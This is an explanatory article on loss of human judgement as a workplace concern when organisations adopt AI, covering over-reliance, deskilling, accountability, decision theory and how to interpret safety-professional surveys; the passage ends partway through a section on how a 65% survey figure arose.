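# Loss of human judgement as a concern when organisations adopt AI, and what surveys show about how widely it is felt

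## What organisations mean by losing human judgement

Loss of human judgement is a concern that managers, employees and regulators raise when organisations adopt artificial intelligence (AI). The fear is that staff will stop weighing decisions themselves, or will hand decisions to a system that should not make them. Human judgement here means weighing evidence, context and consequences to reach a decision that no fixed rule settles, such as whether to stop a machine because of an odd noise. Surveys about AI at work often list the concern beside privacy, cost, cyber risk and job loss. The concern is older than today's AI, and psychologists have studied excessive trust in automation for decades, notably in aviation.

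In *Majority of Health and Safety Professionals Fear AI Over-Reliance as Adoption Increases*, an article for the training company Astutis, Moore (2026) describes a fear that organisations will leave too many decisions to algorithms and that the expertise that safety depends on will wear away. Moore has worked in workplace safety for nearly four decades. An article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2026) describes the assumption behind this fear, which is that safety practice has long relied on a person's judgement as the last safeguard, even where most of the work is automatic.

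Moore's description includes two different fears, that a firm will hand its decisions over to AI and that its staff will lose their expertise. A firm can hand over a decision quickly, but expertise takes years to fade, and it can fade even where people still make all the decisions. Practitioners also use the phrase "losing human judgement" when staff accept a machine's advice too readily, when juniors never learn to make decisions, and when nobody is accountable for the outcome.

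An example helps to distinguish these. Suppose a car-parts factory uses AI to monitor its production line. The software reads the sensors, estimates whether a dangerous fault is developing, and recommends stopping the line or keeping it running. A needless stop is expensive, and a missed fault may injure someone. The safety manager has the authority to stop the line.

The factory is invented, but *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a similar real one. In the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, software issued a maintenance warning when sensor readings crossed a threshold, and a plant operator decided whether the warning mattered. Staff had first written the rules by hand, but during the project it became clear that machine learning could replace that work. Many warnings were false, and each warning meant an inspection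 on site, so operators pooled them and used judgement, in the sense above, to choose which to check first.

### The decision passes to the system

In the clearest case, the factory connects the software to the line's controls. The line stops when the estimated risk passes a limit, and the safety manager reads about it afterwards. Similar systems are already in use. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 uses of AI in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, written for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. They included systems that steer quarry vehicles, set fill levels in process plants, and keep a refuse lorry's bin lift from operating while a worker stands in the danger zone. Few people would want a driver to deliberate over the bin lift, so handing a decision to software seems to count as a loss of judgement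 only when the decision needed weighing.

Decisions can also shift from people to software without anyone choosing this. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, describes changes to the criteria for evaluating applicants that one recruiter "didn't notice". The equivalent in the factory would be a software update that raises the threshold for displaying a warning. The manager would still decide how to respond to each warning she sees, but the software would determine which warnings reach her.

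An organisation can transfer decisions to AI while keeping human skills, training and accountability in place. The manager may keep her skills sharp on an older line without AI, where trainees can learn beside her. A named director may answer for the automated line and be able to switch off its software.

### Over-reliance by people who still decide

An organisation can lose human judgement even when its managers keep their formal authority. For example, a factory manager may have the final say over software recommendations but approve every one without looking at the production line. She still makes the decisions on paper, but she is no longer using her own judgement.

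Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat it as a behaviour rather than a feeling. Trust can lead to over-reliance, but people also go along with a machine to save time or reduce their workload. Their definition also covers handing over a decision that should have stayed with a person. Using the term only when a person still makes the decision distinguishes relying too much on AI output from handing the decision over.

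*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies the idea case by case. A user over-relies by accepting incorrect advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure by itself. Suppose the software gives 100 recommendations and five are wrong. One manager rejects those five, while another accepts them and rejects five correct ones. Both agree with the software 95 times, but only the first has exercised judgement.

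One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The manager shows this bias if they can hear a bearing grinding but keep the line running because the screen is green. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, names the bias and defines it as a "tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) call this definition legally expedient but scientifically simplified, because it merges the tendency with the resulting behaviour and leaves out how technical, psychological and social causes interact. They also note that the Act obliges the company providing the system to make awareness of the bias possible, although some of the causes lie in the organisation that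 uses it.

Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments in Australia between 2016 and 2019, is an example of such an organisational cause. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the case in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper reports that staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for volume. This could happen whether or not staff trusted the software. Operators can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a system's output when they should act on it. Chambers and colleagues list alert fatigue among the risks, where operators see so many warnings that they ignore a real one.

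The usual answer to over-reliance is human oversight, in which a person checks, approves or can reverse what an AI system does. The EDPS distinguishes oversight that improves decisions from oversight that is merely symbolic, and takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. In the factory example, the manager would need a working way to override the software, access to the sensor readings behind each recommendation, the freedom to disagree, and the intention to put protecting the workers ahead of output. If any of these were missing, her oversight would not be effective, even if she still signed every form.

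At the extreme, over-reliance transfers the decision to the AI system. In 2017, Durham police in England began using a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the score. European data protection law has a test for such cases. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that a decision is still automated if the person who signs it off does so routinely and never affects the result. The British equivalent, in the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, is whether there is "meaningful human involvement". These rules cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so they would apply more readily to a dismissal than to stopping a conveyor, but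 the test is useful in both cases.

People can over-rely on software without having lost any skill. The manager can do so on the day the software is introduced, when she still knows the line well and would have found the fault if she had gone to look.

### Deskilling of experienced staff

Deskilling is the decline of a person's existing ability through lack of practice. Suppose the software has been right for three years. The manager has checked its record, accepted its recommendations and stopped inspecting the line. One night the software fails, and she can no longer tell a harmless vibration from a dangerous one. She lost this ability even though she had not over-relied on the software, since its accuracy justified accepting its recommendations.

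Researchers disagree about how over-reliance relates to deskilling. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the medical literature and found that some papers treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others as a possible consequence. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, attributes deskilling to repeated automation bias, but acknowledges that each act of delegation may be reasonable on its own. If each is reasonable, it is hard to see why together they should count as bias. Ibrahim and colleagues give a clearer account, which separates over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from overdependence, a habit of letting the machine do what one could do oneself. Both can lead to deskilling, and either can arise without the other. The manager with the accurate software, for example, is overdependent but not over-reliant.

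Deskilling can be detected because an experienced person's performance can be compared with how they performed earlier. *AI as Teammate* describes it as the most visible of the skill losses for that reason, and as the most straightforward to treat in principle, by bringing back the practice. Detecting it requires a test without the AI. The Safety Mag's *AI won’t take your job—but it might take your safety skills*, an opinion article, calls the slow movement of competence from workers to systems "safety capability drift". It argues that most organisations measure incidents, compliance and response times, but far fewer measure whether skills survive when the system fails. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a periodic test of operators' decisions without the system's support.

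### Juniors who never form judgement

Failure to form judgement means that junior staff, such as the manager's trainee, never acquire an ability because AI does the work through which people used to learn it. In the factory, trainees used to check doubtful warnings in person, make a guess, and find out whether they were right when a technician opened the machine. With the software in place, they see a recommendation and an outcome but no longer make a guess themselves.

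The medical literature has several names for the failure to develop a skill because of reliance on AI. Natali and colleagues call it "upskilling inhibition". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "never-skilling", a term it traces to Berzin and Topol, and adds "mis-skilling", in which a person learns a skill incorrectly from the AI's errors. For example, a trainee who learned from software that routinely missed one type of fault would confidently make the same mistake.

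This differs from deskilling because there is no earlier performance against which anyone could notice a decline. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes this point about product development, where the gap stays invisible until a new kind of problem calls for judgement that nobody in the organisation has had to build. Either loss can also occur without the other in the same workplace. The manager may keep her judgement by inspecting the line every morning, while her trainee works at the screen and never develops it. Or the factory may train its new staff on simulated faults but let the manager's skills decline from lack of practice.

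Seniority does not reliably show who is at risk. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that an experienced clinician can still be nearly a beginner with a particular kind of case. A manager who moves to a battery line after twenty years in the press shop, and has AI there from the start, may never develop judgement about batteries. Similarly, the plant operators whom Herrmann interviewed assumed that a proposed supervisor, who would approve maintenance steps for a whole series of workstations, would lack the experience that comes from the details of daily maintenance.

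### Nobody answers for the decision or can make an exception

Finally, suppose the manager is skilled, checks each recommendation properly and trains her juniors well, but the company has never settled who is responsible for a wrong decision. She relied on the risk estimate, the data team tuned it, and a supplier built the model. After an injury, each can blame another, so no one is clearly responsible even though a person made the decision.

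The law gives employers little room to shift responsibility onto an AI system. HSE states that British health and safety legislation applies regardless of the technology, and that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. White, a lawyer, adds in *The impact of AI on health and safety prosecutions and sentencing* that an AI system's failure to identify a foreseeable risk is unlikely to be a defence, though it might help to explain the employer's approach and reduce a sentence. Within the firm, the practical worry is whether an identifiable person understands the decision well enough to defend it. EY's *From curiosity to confidence* (2026), a consultancy's guide for safety departments, insists that leaders must clearly own safety decisions. The Association for Project Management's *Leading in an age of cognitive risk* describes a profession that has to govern, and account for,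 AI that it does not fully understand.

Human judgement also includes making exceptions, because a person who answers for a decision has both a reason and the standing to depart from the usual result when a case is odd. EDPS gives the example of a welfare claimant whose income records conflict or whose hardship no document shows. A well-designed system would pass the case to a person, but EDPS warns that many systems have no way to do this. The person also needs to be able to act. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. The EDPS checklist includes a "stop-the-line" authority for operators to halt the automated system without reprisal. The factory's manager needs the same protection when she stops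 the conveyor and turns out to be mistaken.

An organisation can hand a decision over to AI completely and still have someone clearly accountable for it, such as the director who answers for the automated line, so this loss is also separate from the others.

### Neighbouring worries

Surveys often place loss of human judgement so close to other concerns, most commonly inaccurate output, that the answers are hard to separate. Chambers and colleagues list over-reliance and deskilling as human-factors risks and put erroneous safety assessments in a different category. That seems right, because better software would fix inaccuracy but might make deskilling worse by giving staff less reason to practise. Errors can even protect judgement for a time. The false alarms in Herrmann's car plant threatened to erode trust in the system, but they also kept operators walking out to look.

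Losing human judgement is also different from losing jobs. The factory could keep every employee and have none of them make decisions, or it could halve its staff and leave the rest in full control of the line. The Safety Mag article identifies over-reliance on AI, rather than replacement by it, as the main risk in safety work.

Loss of human contact is harder to separate from loss of judgement. FM magazine's *AI concerns are more complex than technology replacing people* reports on a survey of the general public by the consultancy EY, which concluded that people worry less about being replaced than about critical thinking, choice and autonomy losing their value. The article then discusses personal data and human connection. A patient who accepts a diagnosis made by software but wants a doctor to deliver it in person is worried about losing contact, while one who would accept a written message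 if a doctor had weighed the evidence is worried about losing judgement.

Even when a survey carefully separates its answer options, a single option can cover several meanings. Moore's survey offered respondents "over-reliance on technology versus human judgment". A respondent who chose it might have been worried about colleagues being careless, colleagues losing skills through lack of practice, or machines operating with no one in charge.

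### How to read a survey figure

Interpreting a survey about the loss of human judgement starts with knowing who answered it. Safety managers, office staff and company directors see different parts of the same system, so a percentage from one group is little guide to another. Respondents may also be giving their own view or their organisation's, which are answers to different questions.

How the survey reached its respondents matters at least as much. A random sample is drawn by chance from a list of the whole population, which makes it possible to estimate the error. For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 respondents and an even split, that is about five percentage points either way, provided that those who declined to answer resemble those who took part. A convenience sample is made up of people who were easy to reach, such as a company's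 customers or members of an online panel. The formula doesn't apply to such a sample, however many people reply. Moore's respondents came from a training company's survey of its learners. Chambers and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn, arguing that professionals from all the relevant sectors use it. That is a fair argument about coverage, but it doesn't show that the people who replied are typical.

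The question format can change how worries rank in a survey. A single-choice question lets each respondent pick one answer, so the shares add up to 100%. A multiple-response question lets them tick several, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. In an invented group of 100 managers, 80 worry about privacy, 70 about judgement and 60 about cost. If they are asked to tick every worry they have, privacy ranks first. If they are asked for their single biggest worry, 45 might choose judgement, 35 privacy and 20 cost. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures how many managers share a worry and the second how many consider it their biggest.

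Some surveys offer no list of concerns and instead collect unprompted answers, which respondents give in their own words. These answers show what comes to mind first, but they miss worries that people hold and don't think to mention, and someone must sort them into categories. Chambers and colleagues asked open questions and grouped the risks themselves. They also removed 47 entries as invalid, some because the sender had only wanted to voice a negative opinion of AI. That was sensible for a catalogue of real uses, but it would seriously distort a measure of concern.

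On an agreement scale, respondents rate how strongly they agree with a statement, and the headline figure depends on which answers the writer counts. If 15% strongly agree, 35% agree, 30% are neutral and 20% disagree, a writer could honestly report 15% or 50%, or carelessly say that 80% do not reject the statement. The headline figure also depends on how categories are combined. One headline figure in Wolters Kluwer's *Workplace safety leaders are adopting AI, but warn guardrails are needed* (2026) includes every respondent with at least one concern, a number that tends to rise when a survey lists more concerns.

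A sponsor's commercial interests can also affect a survey's results. Astutis sells safety training, so it has an interest in finding that the profession feels unprepared. Wolters Kluwer's Enablon business, which ran its survey with the National Safety Council, sells safety software and has an interest in finding buyers who are ready but want safeguards. Such interests rarely require anyone to falsify a number, but they can affect which questions the survey includes, whom it reaches and which results appear in the press release. A figure from a sponsored survey is therefore more useful when the full questionnaire accompanies it.

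## Theoretical arguments for and against the worry

Surveys can measure how many people fear losing human judgement, but not whether the fear is justified. Arguments about this predate today's AI. Some writers hold that people should keep making certain decisions however well a machine performs. Others have no objection in principle, but expect automation to weaken the skills of the people who supervise it, or to leave them with the blame. A large body of research on how poor human judgement often is counts against both positions.

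### Calculation and judgement

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy this way. He set out his objections in the 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. According to Just Tech's summary, his argument rests on a distinction between deciding, which is computation that a programmer can ultimately write down, and choosing, which is the product of judgement and takes in things that have no mathematical form, such as emotions. Weizenbaum concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

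University of St Andrews lecture slides on Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describe his target as the "imperialism of instrumental reason", roughly the habit of treating every question as a question about means. He did not claim that AI was impossible. The slides retell his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. The scientists did not think a moral objection was enough, so they argued about means and proposed the widespread use of landmines, which would also kill people.

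Software in the car-parts factory can calculate whether stopping the line is cheaper than running it, but only after someone has settled how much danger to workers is acceptable for the sake of output. In Weizenbaum's view, that is a choice a person has to make.

This argument is about who should decide, not who decides better, so no accuracy test can refute it. For the same reason, it gives an organisation little help in choosing which decisions to leave to people. That choice depends almost entirely on which decisions count as important, and many that firms automate, such as how far to fill a tank, usually don't. The argument also relies on a comparison between the machine and a person who shows compassion, but the Robodebt staff who processed debt notices against volume targets had little opportunity to show any.

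### The hardest cases without the practice

Bainbridge (1983) raises a more practical objection in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. In her account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

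Operators usually take over from an automated system when something has gone wrong, so a takeover requires more skill than normal running does. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, experienced operators perform like beginners and can no longer tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for this.

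Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She sees a deeper problem when a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, using more information at greater speed. Nobody can then check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge calls the supervisor's job "an impossible task", because the supervisor can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the firm had considered inadequate.

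The damage may take a generation to appear, because the first people to monitor an automated plant once ran it by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that such plants are "riding on their skills", which later operators cannot have. Her remedies include a period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

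Bainbridge's paper also contains evidence for the other side. In one study she cites, pilots using the autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies Bainbridge described remained. The argument for the worry is strongest where a person must step in within seconds or minutes. Bainbridge concludes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so a lawyer with an afternoon to check an AI-drafted contract is in a better position than a pilot, provided the lawyer still knows how to read a contract.

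### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens to operators after such a failure. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This reverses the worry that nobody will answer for an AI system's decisions, because somebody does answer for them, but it is the wrong person or only one of several people who should.

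At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. News coverage focused on human error, and one report mentioned only at its end that the design made the plant hard to control.

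Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. American headlines blamed the crew, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, the situation Bainbridge had described.

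Elish's most recent case is from 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking for self-driving mode. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at her phone. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and when Elish wrote, it was the driver who faced possible criminal charges.

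Elish picked these cases to explain an idea, so they cannot show how often such blame occurs. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story broke. Elish also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her argument is about how people divide responsibility for the accidents that still happen.

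### Prediction and the value of outcomes

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that recent AI lowers the cost of prediction, by which they mean using information one has to produce information one lacks. A decision also requires a value for each possible outcome, and they call working out these values judgement. This is narrower than the usual sense of human judgement, which also includes weighing the evidence.

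Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, model a decision as a standard problem of choice under uncertainty. The decision-maker picks the action x with the highest expected payoff, Σ p(θ | s) × u(x, θ), where θ is a possible state of the world, p(θ | s) is its probability given a prediction s, and u(x, θ) is the payoff from action x in that state. Textbooks usually treat u as known. In this account, AI supplies p, but a person has to work out u, which takes time and effort.

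Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew for certain whether the payment was fraudulent, the decision would be easy. If AI puts the chance of fraud at 10%, the bank also has to know how much it would lose by approving a fraudulent payment or refusing a legitimate one, and the prediction includes neither figure.

On this view, better AI can make judgement more valuable, because people can use a good prediction to decide which situation deserves their thought. The 2018 paper adds that the useful kind of judgement changes. Without a prediction, a cautious manager takes the safe option by default, so judgement helps when it reveals a hidden opportunity. Good predictions lead her to take the risky option more often, and she then needs judgement to spot hidden costs. For example, once the factory's software is usually right that the line can run, it becomes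 more valuable to have someone who notices a contractor working behind the guard.

The same paper explains why sensible people hand over decisions that they would have made better. A manager who monitors more kinds of decision gets worse at each one. She does best to concentrate on those where her judgement matters most and leave the rest to the machine, including some that her input would have improved. She keeps the formal authority, but the machine has what the paper calls "real authority". Some human judgement is therefore lost even when she uses her attention well. However, the model assumes that she chooses how much to monitor. An employer who wants to cut staff may choose for her, and give her more to monitor than she would take on herself.

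Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2018 that no machine could work out payoffs. They expected this to change because machines could learn from every human override, although rare events, privacy and workers' reluctance to train their replacements might slow the change. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, a paper prompted by a commercial AI model for cheap automated decisions, divides the task more finely, into evaluation, judgement and authorisation. Evaluation means scoring a proposal against a criterion, which machines can now do at low cost. Judgement means deciding whether the criterion is the right one, and authorisation means committing the organisation to act. The cost of evaluation can fall without the other two becoming any easier.

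### When to act on a prediction

A simple rule shows where values enter a decision. Suppose that a harm will occur with probability p, that a precaution costs C, and that the precaution would avoid a loss of B if the harm was on its way. Taking the precaution costs C for certain. Skipping it costs p × B on average. The precaution is worth taking when C < p × B, or, dividing both sides by B, when

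p > C / B.

In words, act if the probability of harm exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, where the benefit is the loss avoided.

Suppose stopping the factory's line costs £20,000 and avoids a loss of £400,000 if a dangerous fault is developing. The manager should stop the line when the risk of a fault is above 20,000 / 400,000, or 5%. Over 100 nights when the software estimates an 8% risk, stopping every time costs £2 million, while running every time costs an average of 8 × £400,000, or £3.2 million, so she should stop. At an estimated 3% risk, running every time costs an average of £1.2 million, so she should let the line run.

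Now suppose she thinks £400,000 undervalues a serious injury and puts the loss at £1 million. Her threshold falls to 2%, so she should stop the line even though the estimated risk is still 3%. If the supplier set the software to warn at 5%, the supplier has valued the injury at £400,000 for her, perhaps without either of them noticing.

Weather forecasters have long used this rule. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects thresholds from earlier studies, including 12.5% for gritting winter roads and 2% to 5% for fruit growers. Richardson also tested a yes-or-no rain forecast for five days ahead. Users with a threshold near 30% got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but those below 20% or above 60% got none. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold. This is a reason for AI systems to show people a probability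 as well as a recommendation.

The rule requires accurate probabilities and a numerical value for every consequence, a requirement Weizenbaum would have disputed. It also assumes that only the long-run average matters. Lecture notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a catastrophe may be unlikely enough to fall below the threshold and still ruin the user if it happens. With a 2% threshold, a factory following the rule would accept a 1% risk of losing £1 million, even if that loss would close it.

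### The case for relying on human judgement less

All of this assumes that human judgement is worth keeping. The American psychologist Paul Meehl challenged that assumption in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. He gathered about twenty studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a simple statistical formula, on matters such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

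Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But the power to make exceptions is useful only if people use it sparingly, and they use it too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that when experts were free to depart from a formula, their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones.

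Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued in *Noise* (2021) that experts disagree with each other far more than their employers realise. Executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Such errors do not cancel out, since a customer who pays too much leaves and one who pays too little costs the company money. An algorithm that gives the same answer to the same case removes this inconsistency, though it may make the same mistake repeatedly.

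*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge, offers a reply to this. Engineers often treat variation in human performance as a liability, but the paper argues that few of their own solutions would work without it, because those solutions depend on people adapting. The two claims apply to different kinds of variation. When two underwriters price an identical risk differently, at least one is wrong. When an operator departs from a procedure because the situation has changed, the departure may keep the plant safe. It is hard to remove the first kind of variation without discouraging the second.

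More recent comparisons test people against AI instead of simple formulas. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series called FutureEval that compares AI bots with professional forecasters. In June 2025 Metaculus announced that the professionals had "crushed" the bots. In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and a team of ten professionals answered 99 of them. By then the gap had almost closed. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, found that the bots were better than the public but still behind the professionals.

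The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate benchmark in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the current market price on some of these questions, and that none, human or machine, had clearly beaten it. Part of the parity may come from everyone starting with the same good estimate. The Metaculus results do not depend on that benchmark.

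Forecasting is prediction, so Agrawal and colleagues could accept all of this and still say that people must supply the values. Hill cites one comparison that comes closer to testing judgement, in which ChatGPT scored people's creative work about as consistently as expert judges did, though its scores differed from theirs in level and spread. But scoring work consistently is a different task from choosing the criteria. A safety manager, for example, often has to decide what counts as success and may not find out for years whether she was right.

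### Worse reviewers and better results

A small model shows how both sides could be correct. Suppose an AI system errs in a share e of cases, and a human reviewer catches a share c of those errors. The share of cases that still contain an error is e × (1 − c). The figures below are invented.

| AI error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors left | Errors left in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
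| 5% | 60% (alert) | 2% | 200 |
| 5% | 20% (complacent) | 4% | 400 |
| 1% | 20% (complacent) | 0.8% | 80 |
| 1% | 60% (alert) | 0.4% | 40 |

With the weaker AI, complacency doubles the number of errors. If the AI improves while the reviewer becomes complacent, the factory moves from the first row to the third. She then catches only a third of the share of errors she used to, but the errors left drop from 200 to 80. Results improve even though her judgement has declined. At these catch rates, that happens whenever the new AI errs in fewer than 2.5% of cases. An alert reviewer using the new AI would have left half as many errors, as the last row shows.

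The table assumes that reviewers never overrule a correct answer, which Meehl's successors would not have accepted. If the alert reviewer also wrongly reverses 1% of the AI's correct answers, she adds almost 100 errors in 10,000 cases. She still cuts the weaker AI's errors from 500 to about 295, but she raises the better AI's errors from 100 to about 139. Once the AI is accurate enough, a firm that wants fewer errors has to make its reviewers more selective or stop using them for routine cases.

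An error count treats all errors as equally bad. If each of the original 200 costs £1,000, the total is £200,000. If 79 of the remaining 80 cost the same and the last is a missed fault that costs £1 million, the total is £1,079,000. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to expect this pattern, because reviewers have the least practice with rare and severe cases.

The model also does not account for whether the errors are connected. Eighty unrelated mistakes over a year are a nuisance, but one flaw that makes the software miss the same crack in every press could cause all eighty in a week. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. Hill cites a test in which nine leading AI models judged short texts. Because they shared errors, together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

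A lower error rate also does not settle who is responsible for the errors that remain. The complacent reviewer has approved all 80 of them. A worker hurt by one of these errors will want to know why the line kept running, and the reviewer may be unable to explain. Elish's cases suggest that the public will hear that the reviewer signed off well before anyone asks how many recommendations she had to check in an hour.

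## Surveys that ask professionals to choose their concerns from a list

Most surveys about AI at work measure concern by asking respondents to choose from a list. The answers are easy to count, but respondents can only choose concerns the sponsor listed. Two surveys of safety professionals, one British and one American, came out in April 2026. In both, the most common concern was relying on technology at the expense of human judgement.

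### Two surveys of safety professionals

Astutis asked health, safety and environmental professionals in the UK for their single biggest concern about AI in workplace health and safety. Moore reports that six in ten business leaders and nearly half of employees chose "over-reliance on technology versus human judgment". The leaders' next most common choice was "lack of understanding", with 12%, according to *Safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk as adoption accelerates*, an article in the trade magazine FMJ. Astutis (2026) counts owners, directors and department heads as business leaders, and managers, team leaders and everyone below them as employees, so the safety manager in the car-parts factory would probably be an employee.

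If each leader gave one answer, 28% chose something other than these two concerns. No other option can have had more than 12%, so that 28% must be spread over at least three options. Moore mentions privacy, job losses, cost and cyber risk as concerns that ranked lower. Astutis did not publish the full list with its announcement, so readers can't tell whether a concern ranked lower because its votes were divided among several similar options.

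Astutis also announced the 2026 results without a sample size. Some press coverage gives a figure of 920 respondents, but that figure comes from the previous year's survey, which Astutis (2025) described as covering professionals across the globe. The 2026 sample may have been a different size, because the two surveys differ in other ways. In 2025, 28% of respondents were using AI tools in their safety work. In 2026, according to FMJ, only one in ten reported active use. Real use is unlikely to have fallen by almost two-thirds in a year, so Astutis probably changed the question, the mix of respondents or both.

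The missing sample size affects some conclusions more than others. If only 50 leaders replied, the margin of error on the 60% who chose over-reliance would be about 14 percentage points, even if they were a random sample. Over-reliance would still be far ahead of an option chosen by 12%. The gap between leaders and employees, a little over ten points, is much less certain. It could easily arise by chance with 50 people in each group, but probably not with 500.

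Asking leaders for their single biggest concern also doesn't show how strongly they hold it. A leader who is barely worried about AI still has to choose something, unless the list includes an option for having no concerns. Astutis found that over 63% of leaders were optimistic about AI's potential in health and safety, and 60% chose over-reliance as their biggest concern, so at least 23% must be in both groups. FMJ's article describes the 60% as employers who are "worried about" over-reliance, but their answers don't establish that.

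The American survey appears in *The Safety Shift* (2026), by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, a non-profit that campaigns against preventable deaths. The 1,053 respondents answered a 15-minute online questionnaire in February and March 2026. Of these, 46% were senior safety professionals, 25% senior operations staff, 24% managers of safety teams and 5% IT staff. The sponsors wanted to survey leaders and managers, so the results leave out the workers whom safety departments protect.

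The most common concern was "Overreliance on AI instead of human judgment", chosen by 51% of respondents. Data privacy and security was chosen by 50%, poor-quality data leading to inaccurate outcomes by 42%, lack of transparency in how AI makes decisions by 38%, and job displacement or de-skilling by 30%. No concerns were reported by 10%. These shares add up to 221%, so respondents could choose more than one answer, and those with any concern chose 2.3 on average.

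In the same survey, the answers to a question about AI's main benefit add up to about 100%, which suggests that each person could choose only one. The most common answer, predicting and preventing incidents, was chosen by 30%. The gap between this figure and the 51% for over-reliance may come entirely from how many answers people could choose for each question, so it doesn't show that worry about AI outweighs enthusiasm for it.

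### Where the 65% came from

The share usually quoted from the American survey is 65%, not 51%. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer wrote that 90% of respondents had at least one concern and that 65% cited over-reliance as a key risk, as if both figures described the whole sample. The National Safety Council's *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026) gives the same two figures. The council's magazine, Safety+Health, then repeated them in *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*, which presents the 65% as a share of respondents.

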